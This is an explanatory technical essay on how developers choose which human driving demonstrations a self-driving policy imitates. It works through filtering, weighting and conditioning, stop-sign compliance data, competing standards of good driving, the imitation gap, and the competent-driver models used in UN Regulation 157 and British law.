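# Choosing which human drivers and demonstrations a self-driving policy should imitate

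## How imitation learning uses fleet logs, and three ways to choose the data

Imitation learning trains a machine on examples of somebody else doing the task. For self-driving cars, the examples are recordings of human drivers, and the result is a *policy*, a function (nowadays a neural network) that takes in sensor data and outputs what the car should do next, either as steering and acceleration or as a path for the next few seconds. Engineers call a system end-to-end when one trainable model handles every step from camera image to motion. Most such systems learn from human driving logs, and *DriveZero* (2026), which proposes an alternative, points out that the quality and coverage of the logs limit what the policy can learn.

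Imitation learning is attractive because nobody has to write down what good driving is. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) count this among its strengths, since reinforcement learning needs an explicit numerical reward. They also warn that demonstrations are often noisy and may contain poor driving. People follow too closely, cut in and glance at their phones, and a policy that imitates every driver also learns from this bad driving.

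Developers therefore choose what the policy imitates. They can drop some recordings (*filtering*), give some more weight in training (*weighting*), or label each recording, for example as "cautious", and request one of the labels when the car drives (*conditioning*). Together, these methods are called *curation*. All three require some idea of which driving is worth copying, which imitation seemed to make unnecessary. How much that idea matters depends on how the methods change the policy, which can be worked out with a little algebra.

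### What a log contains

A fleet log is the sensor and control data that many vehicles record in ordinary use. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes the carmaker Xiaomi's log, which combines video from eleven synchronised cameras at 30 frames a second, data from one lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), and measurements of the car's own state. Xiaomi cuts the recordings into clips of about 30 seconds, each with nearly 10,000 camera images. Software then labels the objects, lane boundaries, traffic signs and traffic lights. None of these core labels covers how well the driver drove, so anyone who wants to select clips by driving quality has to add that information.

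According to *TerraTransfer* (2026), production systems learn from hundreds of thousands of hours of human driving. Public datasets are far smaller. NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV, for example, holds 306,152 clips of 20 seconds from 25 countries, about 1,700 hours in total, according to a comparison in *CROWD* (2026).

Xiaomi collects driving data mostly with its own data-acquisition fleet. Customers' cars provide a less complete record. According to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, its cars may generate telemetry and driver-assistance data continuously, but Tesla collects video clips only in limited scenarios, and its "Fleet Learning" collection is opt-in. Some of the driving recorded by customers' cars is also automated, so *PAVE* (2025), a dataset of more than 140 hours from production cars, marks each segment as human or automated. A developer who doesn't separate the two trains the new policy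 partly on the old one's driving.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of imitation is *behaviour cloning*, which treats driving as supervised learning. Each recorded moment pairs a situation $s$ with the action $a$ that the human took. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy $\pi_\theta$, by minimising the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the log. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, trace the idea to ALVINN, an early three-layer network that followed roads using a front camera.

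*Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey, 2025) gives the standard result that minimising this loss is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human policy and the learned one. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. So if 60 of 100 drivers wait at a merge and 40 go, the perfect clone waits with probability 0.6, regardless of which choice is safe or legal.

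In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Schwartz, who run the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argue that the objective in end-to-end learning favours the "common & incorrect" over the "rare & correct". Their examples are rolling stops, queue-jumpers and reckless drivers. Mobileye has an interest in the argument because it sells a competing design with explicit rules, but the argument is basically right, although the loss itself keeps the rare correct action at its true frequency. That action disappears altogether when the car always takes the single most probable option.

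The older squared-error version of the loss can produce an action that no driver took, because it is minimized by predicting the average of the recorded actions. Suppose that waiting means 0 m/s and going means 10 m/s. In the 60/40 merge, where 60% of drivers wait, the squared-error clone enters the lane at 4 m/s. Policies that output a full probability distribution can avoid this.

Even a good clone drifts, because a small error takes the car slightly outside the situations in the log, where its next action is less reliable and takes it further out. This is called *covariate shift*. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) recounts Ross and Bagnell's result that the total error can grow with the square of the drive's length, since an error at the start can spoil every step that follows. In DAgger, the classic remedy, the policy drives, an expert gives the right action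 for the situations it gets into, and those answers are added to the data. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related approach from the driver-assistance company comma.ai, which trains a policy in a simulator learned from real driving, where the policy is exposed to the consequences of its own mistakes, and then deploys it on real roads. The supervision still comes from human driving decisions, so the choice of humans still matters.

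### One loss for all three operations

Filtering, weighting and conditioning are all settings of a single formula:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \,\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, c_i)$$

Here $i$ runs over the recorded examples, $w_i \ge 0$ is the weight of example $i$, and $c_i$ is an optional label that the policy receives as an extra input. With every $w_i = 1$ and no label, this is plain behaviour cloning.

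Filtering sets each weight $w$ to 0 or 1. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that keeps only the x% of the data with the best outcomes. Weighting lets $w$ vary continuously. *Offline Imitation Learning Through Graph Search and Retrieval* (2024) explains that a common choice is the exponential of the action's *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action turns out than the average action in the same situation. This choice comes from offline reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward using recorded data alone. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Self-Supervision for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) combines filtering and weighting, discarding robot recordings below a quality threshold and weighting the rest by their quality scores.

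Conditioning leaves the weights at 1 and gives the policy $c$ as an input. Driving research has long done this with navigation commands. When "turn left" is an input, the policy does not have to infer which way the human driver intended to go. A label for quality or style can be supplied in the same way.

A developer can draw training examples with probability proportional to $w$ instead of putting the weights into the loss. The result is the same in expectation, and *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning garment-folding robot, points out that sampling this way saves computing because the computer almost never loads a frame with a tiny weight. A team that rebalances its sampling is therefore weighting its demonstrations.

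### What a weight does to a policy

Let $d(s)$ be the share of situation $s$ in the log and $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ the frequency with which human drivers choose action $a$ there. For a large log the weighted loss, leaving labels aside, is proportional to

$$-\sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\, w(s,a)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Now define $Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\, w(s,a)$, the average weight of the driving recorded in that situation, and pull it out of the inner sum:

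$$-\sum_s d(s)\,Z(s) \sum_a \frac{\pi_h(a \mid s)\, w(s,a)}{Z(s)}\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The fraction is a probability distribution over actions, since it sums to one. The inner sum is smallest when the policy equals that distribution, so within a situation

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_h(a \mid s)\, w(s,a)}{Z(s)}.$$

The learned policy takes each action with probability proportional to how often humans take it, multiplied by the action's weight. We call this the *effect on actions*. *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of the same form for a more complex kind of policy.

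The factor left outside the inner sum is $d(s)\,Z(s)$, so each situation counts in training as if its share of the log had changed in proportion to its average weight. This *effect on situations* occurs whether or not the developer wants it. For example, a filter meant to remove bad merging also makes merges a smaller share of the training data.

How heavily the data weights each situation would not matter with unlimited data and a network able to represent anything, because the policy would reach its best possible form in every situation whose average weight is above zero. Real training does not reach that point. Parekh and colleagues show that if a behaviour makes up a share $\rho$ of the data, the policy's error on it can be as large as the total loss divided by $\rho$, so the error on a behaviour with a 1% share can be a hundred times the total loss. They also tested this on a simulated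 robot arm that picked up blocks from three regions of a table. When they cut one region from 21 demonstrations to 9 and kept the total at 63, success in that region fell significantly, whichever region they chose. A robot arm with 63 demonstrations is very different from a fleet log, but the bound does not depend on the robot.

Some curation methods select clips only by the situation they show. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) reports that NVIDIA drew about 3.1 million 20-second clips from a larger corpus to match a target distribution of driving attributes, though it did so for a model that generates video, not for a driving policy. In their survey, Xu and colleagues propose scoring clips by risk, the model's uncertainty and rarity, with no term for whether the human drove well. Selecting clips by such a score can still change the mix of driver actions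 in the data. A clip may be risky because the recorded driver drove badly, so a developer who collects risky clips can also end up collecting bad driving.

Conditioning the policy on a label $c$ has the same effect on actions as weighting each example by the probability that its action earns the label in that state. By Bayes' rule, the conditioned policy is proportional to $\pi_h(a \mid s)\,P(c \mid s,a)$. But conditioning keeps every example in the training set, so a clip of bad driving, under its own label, can still teach the network what a merge looks like.

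### A merge, worked through

An example fleet log holds 100 clips of drivers approaching a merge and 100 of open road. In the merge clips, 60 drivers wait for a larger gap and 40 go. A reviewer marks each clip smooth or rough. Of the 60 clips where the driver waits, 48 are smooth and 12 are rough because the driver brakes late. Of the 40 where the driver goes, 12 are smooth and 28 are rough because the car behind has to brake. The open-road clips are all smooth. In the weighting row, rough clips get half the weight of smooth ones.

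| Operation | Policy waits | Policy goes | Merges as share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Filtering: keep smooth clips only | 80% | 20% | 37.5% |
| Weighting: smooth 1, rough 0.5 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 44.4% |
| Conditioning, label "smooth" | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Conditioning, label "rough" | 30% | 70% | 50% |

Filtering for "smooth" clips and conditioning on the "smooth" label give the same policy at the merge, but filtering cuts the share of merges in the training data by a quarter, to 37.5%. With conditioning, merges are also 37.5% of the clips labelled smooth, since it keeps the rough clips in training but doesn't add smooth ones. A blunter filter that removed every clip in which the driver went instead of waiting would produce a car that always waits, however long the gap.

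Keeping only the demonstrations marked as successes changes the policy little when the actions have similar success rates. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an extreme case, in which demonstrators choose equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating only the successes makes the policy choose the better option 50.5% of the time, which raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better option would raise it to 50.5%. Filtering on noisy marks is therefore a weak way to improve a policy, but it is fairly safe, since Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate.

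### Driver, trip, clip or moment

So far, each weight has applied to a single moment. In practice, developers often assign one weight to something larger, such as a clip, and every moment in it gets that weight. An action's effective weight is then the average weight of all the recordings in which somebody took it. For example, if a clip is discarded because the driver brakes hard at second 25, a tidy merge at second 8 is discarded with it.

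Selecting by *driver* is the coarsest option. It includes or excludes all of a person's driving, including where and when they drive, so it greatly affects the mix of situations in the data. It also requires knowing who drove. Tesla promises in its *Customer Privacy Notice* that it does not by default associate driving data with a customer's identity or account, and an earlier message to owners, which Electrek reproduced, ruled out searching Tesla's system for the clips of a specific car. Selecting by *trip* doesn't require knowing who drove, but it still keeps or drops hundreds of decisions together.

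The *clip* is a convenient unit because the logs already come in clips. *AXE* (2026) describes a driving competition entry that kept 1,400 of about 10,000 labelled clips, chosen for scenario coverage, for past failures and by searching scene descriptions. A developer who selects single *moments* can keep the merge and drop the hard braking, but has to judge every moment separately, usually with a learned score that can be wrong.

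There is little evidence on how much the unit of selection matters. *SafeMIL* (2025) compared weighting whole trajectories with weighting single moments in two simulated control tasks and found similar safety and reward. In robotics, *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) filtered whole demonstrations and raised average success rates by 15–35% over training on everything. But a robot demonstration usually shows one short task, while thirty seconds of city driving can include both a good decision and a bad one. Selecting whole trajectories should therefore work less well for driving than for robotics.

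Selecting longer units by outcome also brings in successes that were due to luck. A driver who pulls out without looking and finds the road empty counts as a success. Russo points out that data selected by outcome over-represent such "lucky draws" from the environment. The policy can copy the action but cannot make the road empty, so it will meet traffic more often than its training data suggest.

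### Testing a curated policy

*Open-loop* evaluation compares the policy's output with what the human did in a recording, which the policy cannot change. In *closed-loop* evaluation, the policy's actions affect what it meets next, in a simulator or on a road. Xu and colleagues' survey describes a mismatch between offline measures and driving performance, and a move in the field towards closed-loop benchmarks. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) likewise scores driving closed-loop on Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark, and uses its own road video only for open-loop tests.

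Open-loop testing has another defect for curated policies, because it predictably favors the policy whose training data match the test data. Suppose the merge policies are scored by average $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, where lower is better. On the original log, the plain clone gets 0.673 and the filtered policy 0.778, so filtering seems to have done harm. On the filtered log, the order reverses, and the plain clone gets 0.592 and the filtered policy 0.500.

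Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*, avoid this by scoring the driving itself. Their method estimates how slightly increasing one demonstration's $w_i$ would affect a given policy, then keeps the demonstrations with the highest estimates. They tested it on NAVSIM v2, a "pseudo-closed-loop" benchmark that rates driving on safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort without full simulation. Training on real data alone scored 84.8. Adding a whole pool of synthetic demonstrations raised the score to 85.5, adding a random quarter of the pool raised it to 85.7, and adding the chosen quarter raised it to 88.3. The ranking of demonstrations also differed markedly between types of policy, which is evidence against any fixed definition of a good clip. Planning software produced the pool, so the result supports choosing demonstrations in general more than it supports choosing among human drivers.

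The chosen quarter differed most from the full pool on one comfort measure, scoring 87.9 against 76.5. The benchmark's designers decided how much weight to give that measure relative to progress or safety. The recorded human drivers scored 90.3 on the same scale.

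## What "good driving" can mean when there is no reward function

Without a reward function, a developer who wants to copy only the good driving in a fleet log needs another standard, and there are at least six candidates. They usually agree because most driving is uneventful, but each sometimes conflicts with another.

| Standard | Good driving is... | A conflict with another standard |
|---|---|---|
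| Common practice | what most drivers do in that situation | Many drivers roll through stop signs, which is illegal |
| Law | what the traffic code requires | A full stop is legal, but a driver following too closely may not expect it and hit the car |
| Crash avoidance | what leads to few and mild crashes | Braking hard for a child in the road prevents a crash and throws the passengers forward |
| Comfort | what passengers find smooth | Early, gentle braking is comfortable, but can surprise the driver behind |
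| Predictability | what other road users expect | Where traffic flows above the speed limit, other drivers expect a car to speed |
| Skill | what the best drivers do | An excellent driver can merge safely into a gap so small that it alarms everybody else |

The standards also differ in how easily a developer can apply them to a clip. Common practice can be found by counting what drivers do, and software can check whether a car followed many traffic rules using a map and the car's speed. Crash avoidance is harder to judge because hardly any clip contains a crash, so the developer has to rely on milder signs of danger. The log records how hard a car braked, but not whether the passengers minded or what the driver behind expected.

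The conflict over gentle braking comes from the Federal Highway Administration's *Leveraging the Second Strategic Highway Research Program Naturalistic Driving Study* (2017), which used recordings of ordinary American drivers in instrumented cars. At 70 mph, drivers aged 45 and over started braking 104 feet farther from a rural junction than younger drivers did. Steven Jackson, who wrote the report, suggests that older drivers may enjoy slowing gradually, and that a younger driver behind them may not expect this and may run into them.

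### How many drivers stop at a stop sign

Stop signs are a good test of the standards because the law is clear. *Compliance with Legal Regulations* (Feest, 1968) quotes the California rule, which requires drivers to stop, not just slow down, at the painted line or, if there is none, before the crosswalk or the road they are about to enter.

In August 2023 Elon Musk live-streamed a drive with Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software team, in a car running version 12 of the software, which learns from video of human drivers. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Elluswamy said only 0.5% of humans actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. They had already obtained a recall over rolling stops in 2022. At one intersection during the drive, the car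 slowed but still rolled over the painted line without stopping.

The 0.5% figure may be misleading because it is a share of drivers, not of stops. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first gives the figure as 5%, and his companion corrects him, saying that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs. If every driver had a 50% chance of stopping fully at each sign, only 0.4% of them would do it at eight signs in a row.

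Independent counts of stops are mostly far higher, and they vary a lot. Drivers in the Federal Highway Administration study reached 0 mph in 49.7% of 396 crossings at rural junctions. Counting any speed below 3 mph as a stop raises the figure to 65.9%, and a 6 mph threshold raises it to 82.3%. Reporters for NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections, where about 24% stopped fully and nearly 71% rolled through. *Behavior at stop sign intersections* reports that about 15% of 2,390 vehicles stopped fully in two north-eastern American towns in 1998.

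The lowest figure comes from a researcher named Trinkaus, who observed the same residential intersections in New York for 17 years. Full stops there fell from 37% to 1%, according to Overdrive's *The improbable fruits of annoyance*. "What most drivers do" can therefore change while the law and the intersections stay the same.

### "Common and incorrect" against "rare and correct"

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue that end-to-end learning favours common, incorrect behaviour over rare, correct behaviour, and their first example is also the stop sign. Such a system learns to maximise $P(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the video so far and $y$ is the path the human took next. At a stop sign, that path is usually a rolling stop.

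If the 0.5% is a share of stops, 1,000,000 clips of drivers at stop signs include about 5,000 full stops. A perfect clone then makes a full stop 0.5% of the time, and a car that always takes the most probable option never does. For the clone to make a full stop half the time, the developer has to give each full stop 199 times the weight of a rolling one. For it to make a full stop 99% of the time, when a share $p$ of the clips show full stops, that relative weight has to be $w = 99(1-p)/p$.

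| Source of the share | Full stops | Clips with full stops, per million | Weight needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elluswamy's figure, read as a share of stops | 0.5% | 5,000 | 19,701 |
| Trinkaus's last count | 1% | 10,000 | 9,801 |
| *Behavior at stop sign intersections* | 15% | 150,000 | 561 |
| NBC Connecticut | 24% | 240,000 | 314 |
| Federal Highway Administration | 49.7% | 497,000 | 100 |

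A weight of 19,701 is possible, but it wastes nearly the whole log. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative, and here it is about 5,100 clips out of a million. The policy also learns any other peculiarities of those 5,000 drivers.

Mobileye's other two examples, rude queue-jumpers and reckless drivers, are different because neither is likely to be the majority in any given situation. But a clone with a 1% chance of doing something reckless in each situation has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred situations. A bad minority is also much easier to correct for than a bad majority, because filtering it out leaves most of the log intact.

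The three examples also break different standards. Rolling through a stop sign is illegal, cutting in may be legal but other drivers resent it, and recklessness causes crashes. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz call all of them "incorrect". They compare the problem to that of language models, whose developers use human feedback to build a reward that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. But somebody still has to decide which standard the feedback should follow.

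Common human error doesn't explain every failure of these systems. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations*, an advocacy group's study based on a vendor's cameras, reports that 44.5% of vehicles did not stop properly at stop signs, but that the red-light violation rate was only 1.7%. Yet NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, has investigated Tesla's system for driving through red lights, in some cases apparently after a complete stop. Few humans do that, so the system probably didn't learn it by copying what most drivers do.

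A correct action can also be rare because the situation that calls for it is rare. Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* analyses how a network struggles to learn from an unusual input when it sees few examples of it and training on other inputs keeps disturbing what it has learned. Stop signs are different because drivers encounter them every day but rarely take the correct action.

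### Why the drivers who stopped did so

Feest distinguished complying with a rule from conforming to it, but he could observe only conformity, so he used it as an indicator of compliance. A fleet log has the same limitation. It records that a car stopped, but not whether the driver stopped for the sign or for a truck crossing in front.

Traffic engineers call the two cases "voluntary full stop" and "stopped by traffic". *Stop Sign Compliance*, a review on an Arizona cycling-law blog, collects four studies in which the share of voluntary full stops was 1%, 4.6%, 15% and 24.1%. It also describes Mounce's study of 2,830 observations at 66 intersections, where violations became less frequent as traffic on the main road increased.

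This helps explain the high figure from the Federal Highway Administration. Of the 411 crossings in its dataset, 332 involved cross traffic or a queue of vehicles. In the other 79, the median driver slowed to 4 mph without stopping. When there was both cross traffic and a queue, the median driver stopped.

Selecting clips with full stops therefore also favors clips with traffic. Suppose 300,000 of the million clips have cross traffic, 700,000 show an empty junction, and 4,500 of the 5,000 full stops happened in traffic. Keeping only the full stops cuts the share of empty junctions from 70% to 10% and leaves only 500 clips of a driver stopping at one. In the other 4,500, the driver usually sets off after another vehicle has passed. A network could easily learn to go only after a vehicle passes, and then hesitate at an empty junction.

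Weighting has a similar problem. With the weight of 19,701, the clone fails to stop in 0.3% of approaches with cross traffic and in 6.6% of approaches to an empty junction, where the only reason to stop is that the law requires it. The overall failure rate is about 4.7% instead of the intended 1%, because empty junctions make up 70% of the approaches but only about 11% of the weighted data.

Dividing each weight by $Z(s)$, the average weight in its situation, could undo the shift towards traffic, but it would not fix the failures at empty junctions. It restores the original mix of situations without changing what the policy learns to do in each. After filtering, each full stop at an empty junction would get a weight of 1,400, and each one in traffic a weight of about 67. This only works if the developer has labelled the cross traffic, and 500 clips would still provide only 500 examples.

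There is only weak evidence that choosing experienced drivers, instead of choosing individual stops, would select for obeying the law. At the 79 crossings without traffic, drivers who covered 20,000 to 30,000 miles a year were 9.1 times more likely to stop fully than those who covered 10,000 to 20,000, but the difference was no longer significant once any speed below 3 mph counted as a stop. Asking drivers about their habits would not help, because those who said they never or rarely rolled through stop signs did it as often as those who admitted to it.

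### The case for driving as others expect

So far, we have treated a full stop as correct because the law requires it. There is a serious argument that an automated car should instead do what people around it expect. Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, complained that designers had considered safety and efficiency but ignored the "driving culture" of the surrounding cars. Tavassoli, Cymbalist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles*, recorded people driving in Los Angeles and found many rolling stops, or "California rolls". They suggested using such data to make automated cars drive more like people, partly to avoid rear-end crashes.

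The rear car is normally responsible for keeping a safe distance, and Mobileye built this principle into its formal safety rules, according to CTech's *Mobileye's Mathematical Approach is the Key to the Autonomous Vehicle Revolution*. An automated car that stops fully and gets hit from behind is therefore not to blame, but it has still been in a crash. Tavassoli and colleagues were writing about the test vehicles of 2019, but they measured human driving. Their argument is a reason to compare how often automated and human-driven cars get struck per mile, but it doesn't include that comparison.

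The argument for following convention looks weak at stop signs. If drivers usually roll through at about 4 mph, a following driver who expects a roll and meets a stopped car has misjudged its speed by only that much. Misjudging the cross traffic on a rural highway can cause a collision at full speed. The argument is stronger on a motorway, where an unexpected manoeuvre can create a large difference in speed.

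The safety case for the full stop is not strong either. A Federal Highway Administration project on warning signs attributes crashes at rural stop-sign junctions mainly to drivers who enter an unsafe gap, not to drivers who fail to stop. *Motorist compliance with standard traffic control devices* found that noncompliance caused very few conflicts between vehicles, and attributed this to drivers judging the risk correctly. It could not establish whether noncompliance was a serious problem. If the standard is crash avoidance, copying how drivers judge gaps matters much more than copying whether they stop completely.

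Drivers who roll instead of stopping fully may look more carefully as they approach. In the Federal Highway Administration study, drivers who rolled spent 74.5% of the time before their slowest point scanning the intersection, against 39.2% for those who stopped fully. Drivers who stopped fully tended to stop first and then look. A developer who keeps only the full stops discards the drivers who looked early, and the outside cameras don't show where anyone was looking.

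Predictability is also difficult because road users don't all expect the same thing. The driver behind may expect a car to roll through a junction while a pedestrian at the crosswalk expects it to stop. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts wanted automated cars to follow traffic rules as a moral baseline and also to behave like a predictable "good driver". A car may be unable to do both at a junction where everybody rolls through. Automated cars aren't always too timid, either. Some participants in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) found the automated vehicles more aggressive than the human-driven ones, or hard to read.

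A fleet that copies a human driving convention can also change that convention. Scoop's *Research shows drivers mimic bad stop sign behavior* describes a New Zealand study in which drivers were significantly less likely to stop when the driver in front had not. Following a driver who did stop had no effect. If people react to automated cars in the same way, a fleet that rolls through stop signs would make human drivers do so more often, and their driving would end up in the next training set.

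### The imitation gap

All six standards measure how well the person in the recording drove. But the policy senses the road differently, so an action that was right for the human can be wrong for the car. Researchers call this difference in what the two can observe the *imitation gap*.

Suppose a hedge hides the main road at a junction from the car's cameras, but a human driver sits high enough to see over it. The road is clear 80% of the time, and the human goes when it is clear and waits when it isn't. Both cases look the same to the car, so a policy trained to imitate the human learns to go 80% of the time whether or not anything is coming. In 16% of its approaches (80% of the 20% when the road isn't clear), it pulls out in front of another vehicle. The car should edge forward until it can see, but no human demonstrated that because none needed to. Filtering the demonstrations for quality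 would not help, because every recorded driver drove perfectly.

*IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) first demonstrated the problem in a 13-by-13 maze. The expert always knew where the goal was and went straight there, while the imitator could see only its immediate surroundings. Because the expert never had to search, the imitator never learned how. When both had the same view, whether full or partial, behaviour cloning quickly reached the best possible score.

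They then built a driving benchmark with Waymax, a simulator that replays nine-second scenes recorded on American roads, and restricted what the simulated car could observe. In some tests it saw only a circle or a cone around itself, and in others they added errors to its position or hid other vehicles at random. They trained one policy by behaviour cloning on 152,808 scenes. A second policy also used reinforcement learning, losing one point for each time step in which it overlapped another vehicle and one for each time step off the road. The table gives the share of test scenes with at least one such event.

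| What the car observes | Collision: cloning | Collision: with penalties | Off-road: cloning | Off-road: with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 22.24% | 21.17% | 7.78% | 6.69% |
| Noisy position | 22.26% | 20.94% | 8.73% | 7.25% |
| Vehicles hidden at random | 23.00% | 21.70% | 7.96% | 6.85% |
| 6-metre circle | 23.47% | 22.73% | 5.73% | 4.49% |
| 4-metre circle | 24.30% | 24.25% | 7.18% | 4.28% |
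| 4-metre cone | 25.16% | 24.65% | 8.34% | 7.00% |

The penalties lowered every figure, though some differences are tiny. But they also helped the car with the full view, and restricting the view to four metres raised the clone's collisions by only about two percentage points. Grislain and colleagues reply that even the full view lacks things a human driver perceives, such as traffic sounds. That is true, but then the experiment cannot separate the imitation gap from the general benefit of penalising crashes. The maze is better evidence that the gap itself does harm.

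The policies trained with penalties braked heavily when a road edge or another vehicle came into view. Human drivers could see farther, so they could anticipate and brake smoothly. A developer who selects clips for smooth braking may therefore be selecting drivers who relied on seeing a long way ahead, which makes the clips bad training data for a car that can't see as far.

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) changed the demonstrator instead. They worked in CARLA, another driving simulator, where the demonstrator is a rule-based program that has the exact position and speed of every vehicle, while the student network has only cameras and lidar. They made the program ignore road users outside the student's camera view, slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming traffic when turning. The student's score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions,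 rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about two kilometres, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 metres. The program's own driving score stayed the same, so demonstrators that drive equally well can produce students that drive very differently in quality.

Nobody can change human drivers in this way after the fact. A developer with a fleet log can at most drop the clips in which the driver reacted to something the sensors missed, and those clips are hard to find because the log doesn't contain what the driver reacted to.

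## The competent driver as defined in law and safety engineering

Regulators and safety engineers also have to define a good driver, because they need a standard to compare an automated car with. They use a *reference driver*, which is a defined model of a competent human driver. Some reference drivers are exact enough to run in a simulator, while others are only a phrase in a statute. They were meant for judging finished systems, but a developer could also try applying them to a fleet log and rejecting the clips in which the human falls short of the standard.

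### The UN's driver model

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which steer and brake for the driver on motorways. It requires the system to avoid crashes that a competent and careful human driver could prevent. The regulation covers three dangerous situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly.

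It offers two models of the competent human. The first can only brake, and in a cut-in it works as follows:

1. The driver notices the other car when its centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
4. Braking rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

The driver brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing) is below two seconds.

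Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car slightly ahead in the next lane is travelling at 40 km/h, so the gap closes at 5.6 m/s. The slower car moves sideways into the automated car's lane at 1 m/s.

| Time since the driver noticed | What the model driver does | Gap, starting from 12 m | Gap, starting from 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Notices the other car | 12.0 m | 9.0 m |
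| 0.4 s | Finishes judging the risk | 9.8 m | 6.8 m |
| 1.15 s | Starts braking | 5.6 m | 2.6 m |
| 1.75 s | Reaches full braking | 2.7 m | Crash at 1.67 s |
| 2.18 s | Matches the other car's speed | 2.0 m | |

Only the first cut-in is therefore preventable under the model, and the boundary is at about 10 m. UNECE acknowledges that an automated car may still be able to avoid the second crash, but the model doesn't require it to.

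The second model is a driver who anticipates. This driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after the other car begins to move sideways on a course that could end in a collision, and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 6 m/s². In the 9 m cut-in, the second driver starts braking about 0.8 seconds before the first, early enough to avoid the crash with about 2 m to spare, even if the braking never exceeds 4 m/s², which the regulation treats as comfortable. The regulation presents both drivers as competent, although the first crashes in this cut-in.

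Neither model closely matches how real people drive. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, took 38 cut-ins from an American study of everyday driving, in each of which the human driver had narrowly avoided a crash by braking. They replaced the driver's braking in each recording with the models' responses. With no response, 24 of the 38 cut-ins would have ended in a crash.

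The first model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, by a median of half a second, and it crashed in three. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of 38 events and once braked for a car two lanes away.

The humans had no crashes partly because the sample included only near-crashes, but this matters little, since only 3 of the 685 original events were crashes. The humans were probably not exceptional drivers, since two thirds of them were under 35 and Olleja and colleagues think the sample is closer to average drivers, or even to worse ones, than to careful and competent ones. If so, a competent driver should have braked earlier than these drivers did, but the first model usually braked later than they did.

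Both models are also limited to a few seconds of emergency on a motorway, and neither includes steering. They do not cover how to choose a lane, when to merge or how fast to approach a junction. For conditions that it does not specify, the original regulation, in the copy that Lexploria hosts, refers only to a "competent and careful human driver".

### "Careful and competent" in British law

British law uses nearly the same phrase but doesn't define it with a model. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the government to write principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated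 vehicles*. Driving below this standard is careless, and driving far below it is dangerous. Courts therefore use the standard to identify bad driving and don't need to rank driving that meets it.

The government published its draft statement in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers instead of higher. Ministers argue that this is already better than average, since the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, says comments close on 9 September and expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

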